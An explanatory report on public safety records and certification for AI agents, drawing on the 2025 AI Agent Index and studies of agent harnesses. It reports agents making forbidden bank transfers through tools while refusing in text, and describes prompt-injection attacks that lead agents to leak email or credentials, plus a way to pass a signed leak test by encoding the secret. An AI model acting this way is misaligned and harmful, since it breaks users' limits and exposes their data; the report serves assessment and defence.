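# Public safety records for AI agents: self-declared badges and tested certification

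## What a safety record for an AI agent has to show

A public safety record for an AI agent is a published entry that lists claims about one identified agent, such as which data it can reach, and the evidence for each claim. An AI agent is a deployed system, made up of a model, instructions, tools and permissions, that takes actions with limited human involvement. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. Outsiders can rarely check a company's claims about the safety of its agent, and a public record might help them. In one two-tier design, developers publish declarations, marked as unverified, of what an agent can access. They can also choose to submit the agent to a test in an isolated environment. Whether this or any other design is practical depends on what a record has to establish, and for whom.

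### What counts as an agent

Definitions of an AI agent differ between fields. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a machine-learning model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory and scaffolding (the software that runs the model in a loop and passes on its outputs). The model acts by issuing commands to tools such as a browser or a payment service. Security researchers now mostly call the software around the model the harness. It shows the model its tools, stores the agent's memory, enforces permissions and carries out the commands.

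In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) screened for four properties instead of choosing a definition of an agent. A product had to do most of a task without continuous input, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a high-level goal, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. Write access matters most for safety. Staufer and colleagues note that an agent can cause harm directly, while a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on its output.

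Chan and colleagues also distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is one user's running copy with its own history, memory and tools. Two customers of the same product may have very different instances if one has connected a calendar and the other a bank account, so a record about the product may not describe either instance.

### Why a safety result for the model does not carry over

Most agents run on a model that another company trained and tested, but the model's test results don't establish that the agent is safe. Experiments that hold the model fixed and change what surrounds it show that the agent's safety also depends on those surroundings.

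Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, simulated a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and explicitly banned splitting payments to get around the limit. They gave two models the same requests with and without a transfer tool. When asked in text to move $2,000, a model refused and cited the limit. With the tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. Llama 3.1 never broke the rule in text, but with tools it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Both models are old, and a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so a buyer can learn little about a current product from the size of the increase.

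Newer models show the same split between words and actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a preprint by two independent researchers, scored text and tool calls separately for six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In some runs of all six, the model refused a request in its final text after attempting the forbidden action through tool calls. There were still 219 such cases when the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer writes) included an instruction to check authorisation before calling any tool. A developer can change an agent's safety by editing that prompt, since its wording moved the share of runs free of forbidden calls by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. Most of the tests were deliberate attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and the tools were mock ones, so the rates don't predict ordinary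 use.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) changed the whole harness in *HarnessRisk*. They wrote 128 sandboxed cases, each pairing an ordinary task with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a plugin description. Researchers call it prompt injection when the agent wrongly treats the planted text as an instruction. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded, for the four models they ran on all three harnesses.

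| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeed more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot, and it is the safest of the four models only on Nanobot. In one case it released newly changed credentials on OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request on Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suspect that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where a text came from and who authorised it, but say that single runs cannot prove this. A language model scored the runs, and its verdicts on attack success agreed with fixed automatic checks 89.7% of the time on a sample, so scoring errors of that size can't account for the gap between the harnesses.

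The model still matters a good deal. In *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol ran on the same harness and each passed 97.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks, but the success rates of attacks against them differed by 39.3 percentage points. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of both harness and model in web-browsing agents. It counted a failed attack as a defence only if the agent could complete a harmless version of the same task, because an agent not capable enough to reach the attack would otherwise look safe. Harness and model each had a significant effect, and so did their interaction. Because of that interaction, a safety record can't simply add a score for the model to a score for the harness, and has to be based on tests of the two together.

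A safety record also has to show an agent's permissions, because they are part of what makes it safe or unsafe. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the harm in an agent's action depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user granted. The same payment is a service or a theft depending on whether the user approved it, and the text the model sees may not show whether they did. Li and Zhao conclude that developers cannot train this kind of safety into a model and must enforce it from outside, by giving the agent only the powers its task requires. That conclusion seems too strong, given how much two models on the same harness can differ, but their narrower point about authority stands.

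A usable record has to specify the agent version, model, instructions, tools and permissions that its claims cover. Even then, a user may add a tool the next day, and Chan warns in *Visibility into AI Agents* that such additions can create new safety problems.

### The buyer's problem

A developer knows how it configured an agent, which tests it ran and which of them went badly, but the buyer sees only a product page. Developers can already make whatever claims they like there, as Chan and colleagues point out, and the people who deal with the agent may be unable to judge them. Published documents don't fill the gap. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and they found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products.

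Buyers can sometimes do without a safety record by checking the agent's work. For example, a company can run its own tests on code an agent wrote. The tests show whether the code works, but not what the agent did with the company's files while writing it.

When a safety claim takes no effort to make, a careless developer can copy it word for word from a careful one. Suppose half the agents on a market are sound and every developer advertises "secure by design". A buyer who reads the phrase still has a 50% chance of choosing a sound agent. Now suppose 90% of sound agents and 20% of unsound ones pass a test. Among the agents that pass, the sound share is $0.45/(0.45+0.10)$, or about 82%. These figures are invented, but in general a claim is informative to the extent that it is easier to make for a sound agent than for an unsound one.

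Penalties for false claims, like tests, can make a developer's safety claims more credible. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that regulators and industries generally accept a supplier's own declaration if a failure would do little harm, if there are suitable penalties for products that fall short, or if the product can be removed from the market. An unchecked claim in a public record is therefore no better than advertising unless a false one exposes the developer to a consequence such as a lawsuit or delisting.

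### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

Standards bodies worked out a vocabulary for this long before AI agents existed. They call the field conformity assessment, the demonstration that something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, sorts assessors by their interest in the product:

- In first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product assesses it. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls still counts as first party, so an "external review" can be a self-assessment.
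- In second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product. A corporate buyer's security team is the obvious case, but the standard also puts consumer groups and regulators here.
- In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

Independence has its limits. A NIST presentation adds, in brackets, that third parties do have a financial interest in the assessment itself.

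A statement that a product meets the requirements is called a declaration when it comes from the developer and a certification when it comes from a third party. A test only produces a result, and someone still has to decide whether that result meets a requirement and sign the decision. A record that gives an agent's score in a sandbox test, with no requirement to compare it against, is therefore not a certification.

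An accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial in specific tasks. It does not examine the agent. A laboratory's accreditation for testing electrical goods doesn't show that it can test agents, so a buyer who sees "accredited" on a certificate needs to know which tasks the accreditation covers. The chain of outside checks also ends at some point. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, and some submit to assessment by their peers.

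Certificates also go out of date. ISO/IEC's vocabulary covers surveillance, meaning repeated checks that keep a statement valid, and suspension and withdrawal when the product no longer meets the requirements. Certification programmes were mostly developed for mass-produced goods, where every unit is supposed to be the same. An agent's developer can change the model or the instructions at any time, after which the certificate describes an earlier version.

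### Three questions inside the word "verifiable"

Calling a safety record verifiable may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that a reader can confirm the record is authentic and unaltered, that a reader can confirm its claim is true, or that the claim, if true, shows the agent is safe.

Suppose a developer publishes a mail assistant with the record "reads email, cannot send it". The developer signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the developer issued exactly those words. Last month, an engineer switched on sending to support automatic replies and nobody corrected the record, so it is now false even though its signature is still valid.

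The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops a standard format for signed records, and the July 2024 draft of its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". W3C adopted the specification as a formal Recommendation in May 2025. W3C uses "verification" to mean checking that a credential is authentic and current, while ISO/IEC uses it to mean confirming truthfulness through objective evidence. Two people can therefore both report that they verified the mail assistant's record when one checked the signature and the other inspected the account's permissions, and only the second would have noticed the mistake. Hardware attestation, a signed statement that particular code ran on a particular machine, gives evidence about the code but not about the record's other claims.

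Now suppose the developer switches sending off again, so that the claim is true. An attacker emails the user a message with a hidden instruction to open a web address with the contents of the inbox appended. If the assistant can also load web pages, the attacker may get the data even though the assistant has sent no email. Carnahan and Phelps give a simpler example of the problem, in which a standard that covers only the cord of a coffee pot, and not the heating element, cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, an access claim that covers email but omits the browser cannot establish that the inbox is safe.

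Chan and colleagues add that a reader must be able to confirm that a certificate belongs to the particular agent instance the reader is dealing with, not to another one. They also advise certifiers to certify only what anyone can feasibly know about an agent. It may be hard to put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule, and a certificate that implies otherwise gives a false sense of security.

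### Who reads the record, and to decide what

A consumer decides whether to connect an inbox or a bank card to the agent, probably in under a minute, and needs a plain statement of what the agent can access and an honest indication of whether anyone checked it. A company buyer decides whether to deploy the agent and with which permissions. It can read a test report and run its own tests, so it mainly needs the exact scope of the tests, to see whether the tested configuration resembles the one it plans to use.

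Platforms decide whether to list an agent or give it access. Chan suggests that a bank could require a digital signature identifying any agent that tries to use its services, and that tool providers could require proof that an agent's operator monitors it. He also warns that services might admit only agents from approved companies and lock users into products that serve them badly.

Insurers need to know how often an agent makes mistakes and how much those mistakes cost to decide whether to cover them and at what price, so a pass mark is of little use to them. Chan and colleagues think that data on how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help. Regulators need the legal identity behind the agent, and a version history that nobody can change without being noticed, to decide where to investigate and whom to hold responsible.

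Other agents may also read safety records. An agent negotiating a purchase has to decide whether to deal with the agent on the other side, which Chan and colleagues compare to a browser flagging a website without a secure connection. The decision has to be quick and automatic, which favours records that software can parse. Software can check a record's signature quickly, but it has to rely on the signer for the truth of the claim.

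## What developers disclose today: the 2025 AI Agent Index

Most people choosing an AI agent today have little information beyond what its developer has published. A public safety record is worth building only if it adds to that information, so it matters how much developers publish and how far buyers can rely on it. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, records what the public could learn about 30 agents at the end of 2025. It shows in detail how much developers publish and provides some evidence about how reliable that information is.

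### How Staufer and colleagues built the Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index began with 95 candidates, found by querying language models and checked against other lists of agents. Besides the four properties described earlier, an agent needed at least one sign of importance: 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or appeared on one of several lists of leading AI companies. It also had to be open to the public, general in purpose and usable without programming skills. Of the 30 agents that remained, 12 are chat products with tools, five are browser agents, and 13 are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

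Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, on subjects from the developer's legal name to known security incidents. Each handled a particular set of fields for every agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers used public documents, websites and demos, and did not test the agents. They generally did not count a safety result for the underlying model as a result for the agent. In the Index, "none found" means that the researchers found no public information, while "none" means they confirmed that the item does not exist.

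The 2025 AI Agent Index sent each company its draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% replied in some form, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The four weeks included Christmas and New Year, so the low response rate may be weak evidence about the companies' willingness to disclose.

The Index's published figures changed when the paper was revised. The University of Cambridge's press page, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (20 February 2026), gives 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents or concerns. The revised paper, which appeared at the FAccT conference in June 2026, gives 227 empty fields and eight such agents. On the press page, browser agents lacked the most safety information (64% of fields, against 63% for enterprise agents), but in the revised paper enterprise agents lack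 the most (66%, against 60% for browser agents). The figures below come from the revised paper unless another source is named.

### What developers leave out

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, these fields make up the 240 entries mentioned earlier. Staufer and colleagues found 135 of them (56%) blank. Not every blank is a failing, since an empty entry for known incidents may only mean that nobody has reported one.

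The missing information that matters most to a buyer is about testing. Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing is available for 23. Of the remaining seven, the 2025 AI Agent Index counts third-party testing as documented for three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The evidence for the other four is weaker. For example, the entry for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code cites a red-teaming benchmark, a set of deliberate attacks, in the system card of the model Claude Opus 4.5.

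A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system, its limitations and the results of tests before release. Publishing one has become common practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but most cards are about models. Staufer and colleagues list only four systems with a card specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because Claude Code's entries for safety evaluations and third-party testing both cite the card for the Opus 4.5 model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not one of the 30 products in the index, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers count only two dedicated agent cards. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 products act independently enough to have what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclose safety evaluations of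 the agent itself for only four of those 13.

General assurances are easier to find. Half of the agents come with a company-wide safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and all but five have a documented compliance standard, often a certificate for the company's data security, such as SOC 2. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that developers share much more about what their agents can do than about safety, and called this a weaker form of "safety washing". The counts only partly support him. Developers report capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for five, so they publish neither for most agents.

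The Index also covers some of the information an access claim would need. It found documented sandboxing for nine agents and a way to pause or stop the agent for 20. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. A website that wanted to look up a visiting agent's safety record often could not tell which agent it was. Developers of seven agents publish stable identifiers that a website can check, while six agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from.

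### Three agents compared

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each type in detail. They describe autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chat product | Browser | Enterprise platform |
| Autonomy level | 2–4 | 4–5 | 1–3 during set-up, 5 once deployed |
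| User approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | None once a task has started | Required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| Published safety evidence | System card for the agent | Research on prompt injection, but no evaluation of Comet | Compliance certificates, and a penetration test without method or results |

ChatGPT Agent is the strongest case for relying on a developer's own safety reporting. OpenAI makes both the model and the software around it, so it can test the two together. Its system card covers attempts to bypass the safeguards, hallucinations, cyber capabilities and autonomy. The agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and its command line has limited network access. All of this evidence still comes from OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues also point out a risk that a system card cannot remove. Because the same chat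 window both answers questions and acts on websites, users may not expect a request to have consequences outside the chat.

HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, is more typical of the enterprise platforms. Its Breeze agents work mostly on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do outside. HubSpot advertises "AI you can understand and verify" and describes its systems as independently audited, but the evidence available to buyers is mostly about data handling. Its *Breeze Agents* page lists security controls for each agent and matches them to published frameworks such as NIST's for managing AI risk. For the Customer Agent, which answers support requests, the listed controls are that the model provider retains no data and that no customer data goes into training other companies' models. Both matter for confidentiality, but neither affects whether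 the agent will follow a hostile instruction in a customer's message.

A buyer could have learned more from the penetration test, a type of test in which specialists try to break into a system. HubSpot names the firm that ran it, PacketLabs, but publishes neither the method nor the results, so a buyer can't tell whether the testers attacked the agents or only the website around them, or what they found.

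There is an outside test of the Customer Agent's behaviour, though it isn't a safety test. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, a page on a commercial review site, reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 standard tasks and scored 69% for complying with policy. G2 counts missing tasks as failures, so the first figure may understate the agent's performance. Still, both figures measure what the agent does, which a compliance certificate for the company doesn't.

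### A test that buyers could not see

Under the Index's rules, Comet's entry for third-party testing was blank, although an outside firm had tested the browser. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how Perplexity hired the security company to attack Comet before launch. In April 2025 the testers showed that prompt injection could make the assistant reveal a user's private Gmail messages. Trail of Bits published its account on 20 February 2026, seven weeks after the Index's cut-off and the same day as Cambridge's press page.

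A buyer in 2025 therefore didn't know that the test had taken place or that Comet had failed it. Perplexity's security lead says in the account that the company closed the gaps before launch, but Trail of Bits describes no retest. Outsiders also kept finding flaws of the same kind. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, 2025) reported that Comet was vulnerable to instructions hidden in web pages. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, a rival browser maker that is developing its own agent, so they had both relevant expertise and a commercial interest in the finding.

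"None found" can therefore mean that nobody tested an agent, or that someone did but didn't publish the results, whether good or bad. Because the Index measures disclosure, a company with good safety practices that it doesn't publicize will look worse than it should. This may apply to the five Chinese agents. Only one has a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the other developers may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

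A full entry needs the same caution, because the researchers did not check whether the documented safeguards work. Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and one of those fields describes a cyber-espionage campaign that used it. Manus, a general-purpose agent, has information in only one field. It is on the researchers' list of agents with known incidents or security concerns, so the only safety information they found about it was apparently a report of such a problem.

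The sample is also skewed towards popular products from well-funded companies, and it excludes agents built for a single field such as law. The results provide little information about the thousands of small developers that a public record would also have to cover.

### Should a buyer take the developer's word?

A developer has logs, source code and a history of failed experiments that an outside tester would not see, and it can test every new version before release. Of the 30 agents, 23 are fully closed source, so outsiders cannot inspect their code. If the developer were candid, its own account would be the best evidence available.

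However, many developers know only their own part of the agent. Almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of the companies that sell them did not make the model. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will configure Breeze, and those customers have no way to inspect the underlying model. A vendor may therefore pass on another company's document. ServiceNow says its Build Agent, which writes software, uses Claude Opus 4.6, and cites Anthropic's system card. That card covers only the model, so a buyer cannot learn from it how safe Build Agent is.

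Reputation gives developers a second reason to be honest, since a large company has more to lose from a scandal than an unknown one. The Index's findings partly fit this, since the most thorough safety reporting came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. But those companies also have the most staff to write reports, and a good reputation doesn't guarantee a report on any particular product. Of OpenAI's five products in the Index, two have agent-specific cards by the researchers' more generous count.

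Reputation also works only if failures become public. Staufer warned on the University of Cambridge page that without proper disclosure, vulnerabilities may come to light only when someone exploits them. Developers of 18 agents in the Index run bug bounties or other programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. These programmes are one of the more convincing signals in the Index, both because they help uncover flaws and because inviting strangers to look for them is riskier for a careless developer than for a careful one.

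The third argument is that the risk of a lawsuit keeps published claims honest, but a company can also reduce that risk by saying less, or by saying it less firmly. Okta's *Auth0 Security AI Agent Model Card* goes further than ServiceNow's sheet in that it covers an agent Okta sells, a test version of an assistant for security administrators. Yet Okta opens the card with a notice that its model cards are for "informational purposes only", are not technical reports and may change. A buyer who relied on such a card would have a weaker complaint if it turned out to be wrong. Laws can counteract this by requiring disclosure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 do so for some risks of general-purpose AI.

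A buyer has the most reason to trust a developer that controls both the model and the agent, publishes specific test results for the two together, and invites outsiders to look for flaws. Few agents in the Index have a developer that comes close to doing all three. For a typical enterprise agent, the developer's statements are reasonable evidence about what happens to the customer's data but weak evidence about what the agent will do.

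The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), who manage agents at work, agreed almost unanimously that a company first needs an inventory of its agents, including who owns each one and where it runs. They also wanted an "agent card", similar to a nutrition label, that lists the tools and systems an agent interacts with, its level of autonomy, and evidence of least privilege, meaning that it has only the permissions its task requires. They wanted these records for use inside a company, but the same details would help an outside buyer. A developer could easily fill in the tools from the agent's configuration. Evidence of least privilege is harder to supply, because someone has to compare the agent's permissions with those it needs.

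## A two-tier record: declared access and an optional sandbox test

A company that keeps agent cards for its own use could publish much of their content. In the two-tier scheme, developers publish this information in a free registry entry marked as unverified, and can then add the result of a sandbox test. Whether buyers benefit depends on how much of an entry they can check themselves and on which developers choose to take part.

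### A record for an invoice agent

Existing proposals agree on many of the record's fields. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes registering agents at three levels, much as governments register companies. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a middle-level entry covers the agent's function, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an "agent profile" that lists the model, its evaluations, the person or company the agent acts for, and the scope of the agent's authority.

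The record below adds a spending limit, an expiry date and a way to report errors. It describes an agent that reads invoices from a mailbox and prepares payments. Both the agent and the company that sells it, Pellow Software, are invented.

| Field | Entry | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Pellow Software Ltd, with its company number | Yes, in the company register |
| Version | Invoice Agent 2.3, with a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its code and instructions | Only a tester who receives the files |
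| Model | Model M, release of 3 August 2026, hosted by its maker | No, only the developer's word |
| Tools | Mailbox reader, accounting connector, payment drafting; no web browser | In the source code, if Pellow publishes it |
| Data read | Messages and attachments in the "Invoices" folder; supplier list | Partly, from the permissions a customer grants |
| Actions allowed | Drafts payments; cannot send email or release money | Mostly, from the permissions a customer grants |
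| Spending limit | £2,000 per payment, £10,000 per day | Only if the customer's bank enforces it |
| Human approval | An employee approves each payment in the bank's app | Yes, a customer can try it |
| Data sharing | Pellow sends invoice text to the model's maker and deletes its own copy after 30 days | No, only the developer's word |
| Dates | Declared 1 October 2026; expires 30 December 2026 | Yes, from the registry's log |
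| Status | "Unverified: the developer's own statements" | Yes, the registry sets it |
| Sandbox test | Version 2.2 resisted 46 of 50 planted instructions on 14 September 2026; version 2.3 not tested | Yes, from the tester's signature, but not the test itself |
| Errors | Report form on the registry; no open reports | Yes, anyone can file or read a report |

For this agent, the sandbox would contain a simulated mailbox and bank. Some invoices would include planted text, such as a notice that a supplier's bank details have changed. Testers would count how often the agent drafted a payment to the wrong account or tried to exceed its limit.

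### Which entries an outsider can check

A customer who has connected the agent can check more than a member of the public can. When the customer connects its mailbox, the mail provider asks it to approve a list of permissions and then blocks anything outside them. If the customer has granted only read permission, it doesn't have to trust Pellow's claim that the agent cannot send email from that mailbox. But Gmail's read-only permission, for example, covers the whole mailbox, so the customer still has to trust Pellow's claim that the agent reads only the "Invoices" folder. Such permissions are also specific to one service, as Chan and colleagues note, so a mailbox permission doesn't show what the agent can do at the bank.

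Source code would show which tools the agent can call and whether it has an approval step. However, most agents in the AI Agent Index are fully closed source. Even when a developer publishes the code, an outsider can't easily tell whether the developer's servers run that same code.

When software runs on the customer's own device, outsiders can find serious flaws by examining its network traffic, without the developer's help. Dennis reports in *Agentic AI gets a trust mark. Does it mean anything?* that researchers examined 444 AI chatbot apps for the iPhone and found 282 exposing access keys or back-end systems through their traffic. Outsiders would learn much less about Pellow's agent, which runs on Pellow's servers. A customer could see encrypted messages going to Pellow but not what Pellow passes on to the model's maker.

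Some services probe agents from outside. agentstatus.dev says it checks who really built an agent, partly from the history of its web domain, and tests the live product for leaks of personal data. It says the policy information it collects is "not a certification stamp".

Outsiders have to take the developer's word for the remaining fields, but the developer can reduce their number. If Pellow's code enforces the £2,000 limit, outsiders have to trust that code. When the customer's bank enforces the limit instead, the customer can look it up, and even an agent deceived by an attacker can't exceed it. Developers who want buyers to believe an access claim should therefore declare limits enforced by another company where possible.

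Developers can also tie a declaration to the agent's own software. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a security framework in which a "behavior certificate" lists an agent's permissions, and software loads the certificate alongside the agent and enforces it. Because the declaration also serves as the configuration, the two are less likely to differ by accident. However, an organisation can sign its own certificate, and outsiders can't see whether the developer's server has loaded it. An ordinary registry entry does not control what a system does once it is running, a criticism that *Law at the Speed of AI* makes of the EU's AI register.

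A public record describes the product as sold, but a customer may change the settings. Hadfield and colleagues would therefore give each running agent an identifier that works like a licence plate. A supplier dealing with a customer's copy of the invoice agent could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry about the agent's authority, depending on how much money was at stake. The supplier would need to learn who the customer was only if something went wrong.

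### When the model, a tool or a permission changes

Suppose Pellow switches to a newer model and releases version 2.3. The access claims stay true because the agent has the same tools and permissions, but the old test result doesn't apply to the new version. The registry should keep that result in the record's history, attach it to version 2.2, and show version 2.3 as untested.

The company that hosts the model can also update it under the same name without Pellow doing anything. The hash of Pellow's code would stay the same, so the registry would get no signal. Naming a dated model release reduces this risk, but only if the host keeps that release fixed.

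The record would become false as soon as Pellow switched on a web browser, so Pellow would have to update the entry before release. The browser would also give attackers a new way to extract data. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that a change to an agent's specifications, such as its model, prompts or tools, or to its environment can invalidate its certificate. The developer would then have to repeat the whole certification procedure, though the certifier may review minor updates faster.

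Changes to permissions may be easier to notice. If Pellow wants the agent to send email, the mail provider will ask each customer to approve that, and an attentive customer could see that the request contradicts the record. But customers see no such prompt if Pellow raises a spending limit in its own code. When a developer removes a permission, the old test remains fairly informative, because the agent can now do less than it could during the test.

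Changes to an agent's instructions are the hardest to handle. Developers may edit them every week, and Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments showed how much the wording can matter. If every edit voids the test result, most agents will be listed as untested most of the time, but if edits don't count, a developer can later remove the instructions that helped the agent pass. A reasonable compromise is a short automatic test after each edit and a full test after a change of model, tool or permission. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes certificates as professional licences for agents, acknowledges that re-certification, emergency revocation and grace periods have no formal protocol yet.

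Developers can forget to update their entries, so the registry would mark Pellow's entry as lapsed after 90 days unless Pellow confirmed it again. If a customer reported that the agent had sent an email, the registry would check the evidence, mark the claim as disputed and give Pellow a deadline to respond. Pellow should not be able to close the report itself, and the registry should ask for evidence such as the message's headers so that a rival can't discredit the agent with an invented complaint.

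### Who takes the free badge

The free entry may come with a badge that the developer can display on its website. Displaying it is voluntary, so its usefulness to buyers depends on which developers choose to do so. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, of which 200 are unsafe, and 80% of the unsafe agents and 40% of the safe ones have the badge. Then 160 unsafe and 320 safe agents have it, so 33% of agents with the badge are unsafe, compared with 20% of the whole market. Of the 520 agents without it, only 40, or about 8%, are unsafe. A buyer who chose an agent because it had the badge would be more likely to get an unsafe one than a buyer who picked at random from the whole market.

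This is adverse selection, in which a badge attracts less trustworthy applicants more than trustworthy ones. This could happen because a free badge is worth most to a developer without a reputation, while a well-known company can sell its agent without a badge. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that it happened with TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites.

Now suppose the registry tests all 480 badge holders, and the test fails 70% of unsafe agents and 5% of safe ones. Of those that pass, 48 are unsafe and 304 are safe, so about 14% are unsafe. The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that an agent is unsafe start at 1 to 4, and each stage multiplies them by the ratio of unsafe to safe agents that get through it:

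$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{0.80}{0.40}\times\frac{0.30}{0.95}\approx 0.16$$

Odds of 0.16 correspond to a share of about 14%. The test more than makes up for the adverse selection, but tested agents are still riskier than agents that never took a badge.

The table changes one assumption, the share of unsafe agents that take the badge, and keeps the rest.

| Unsafe agents taking the badge | Unsafe share of badge holders | Unsafe share of agents without a badge | Unsafe share of holders that pass the test |
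|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| 20% | 11% | 25% | 4% |

The free badge helps only if unsafe agents are less likely than safe ones to claim it, so the registry needs a penalty for false entries, such as delisting.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) badge program offers some evidence on whether developers make false claims when a badge is free. Open-source software projects seeking the badge answer a public checklist of good security practices. Wheeler (2026), in *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System*, describes their claims as mostly self-assertions. According to OpenSSF's *Criteria Discussion*, only about 10% of the projects pursuing a badge reach the passing level at any one time. BSSw's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Program* gives an older, higher figure of 18% (1,019 of 5,735 registered projects in May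 2023). Most projects leave the checklist incomplete when they could simply tick the boxes, which suggests that careless false claims are not the norm. But many of these projects may just have lost interest, and few open-source projects compete for paying customers as agent vendors do.

### Why a missing test result is hard to interpret

If a voluntary test were cheap and everyone knew about it, a missing result could suggest that an agent was among the least safe. Developers of the safest agents would take the test to stand out, the next safest would take it to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst agents remained untested. In practice, a small developer may not know about the test or be able to afford it. Another may release updates so often that any result would soon be out of date. Buyers may also not hear about a test, as happened at first with Comet.

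Hidden failures make this worse. If half of the safe agents and half of the unsafe ones among the 480 badge holders take the test, but the registry publishes only passes, 304 agents have no published result. Of these, 240 never took the test, and 33% of them are unsafe. The other 64 failed it, and 88% of them are unsafe. A buyer who can't tell the two groups apart sees a single group in which 45% are unsafe. That figure is unfair to the developers of untested agents, because it overstates their agents' risk, and it greatly understates the risk of the agents that failed.

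The registry can fix this by opening an entry when a developer submits an agent, before anyone knows the result, and by recording withdrawals and repeat attempts. But fewer developers will volunteer if their failures are public, so the registry could give those who fail a month to correct the flaw and retake the test before it publishes the outcome, as long as the record shows the number of attempts.

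### Services and proposals of this kind

ibuildbots, a small online service, offers both a free check and a paid badge. The free check runs on the developer's own computer, and its report is private, so it doesn't work as a public declaration. For $49 the developer gets five runs in which ibuildbots itself tests the agent in an isolated virtual machine and signs the result. Each run consists of five attacks. In one, a planted instruction tells the agent to print a secret, and the agent fails if the secret appears in its output or in the files that ibuildbots scans.

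ibuildbots is unusually open about what its checks miss. An agent that encodes the secret before leaking it will pass. An agent that is still running after 15 seconds fails the check for runaway spending, even if it is only slow. In the signed version of the test for tampering with logs, an agent that never announces its decisions cannot fail.

For an invoice agent, the free report is probably more relevant than the paid test. Its test hides an instruction in ordinary language among the notes the agent reads, as a fraudster might in an invoice. The paid test plants a line of Python code, which is little threat to an agent that cannot run code. The signed badge is tied to a hash of the agent's source, so it doesn't cover later versions, and ibuildbots says it is not a safety certification. ibuildbots will sign a low score, but a developer whose agent resists only two of the five attacks can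 leave that badge off its website and show one from another run. The site says that an autonomous agent built and operates the service, so a buyer may wonder who is responsible for a wrong result.

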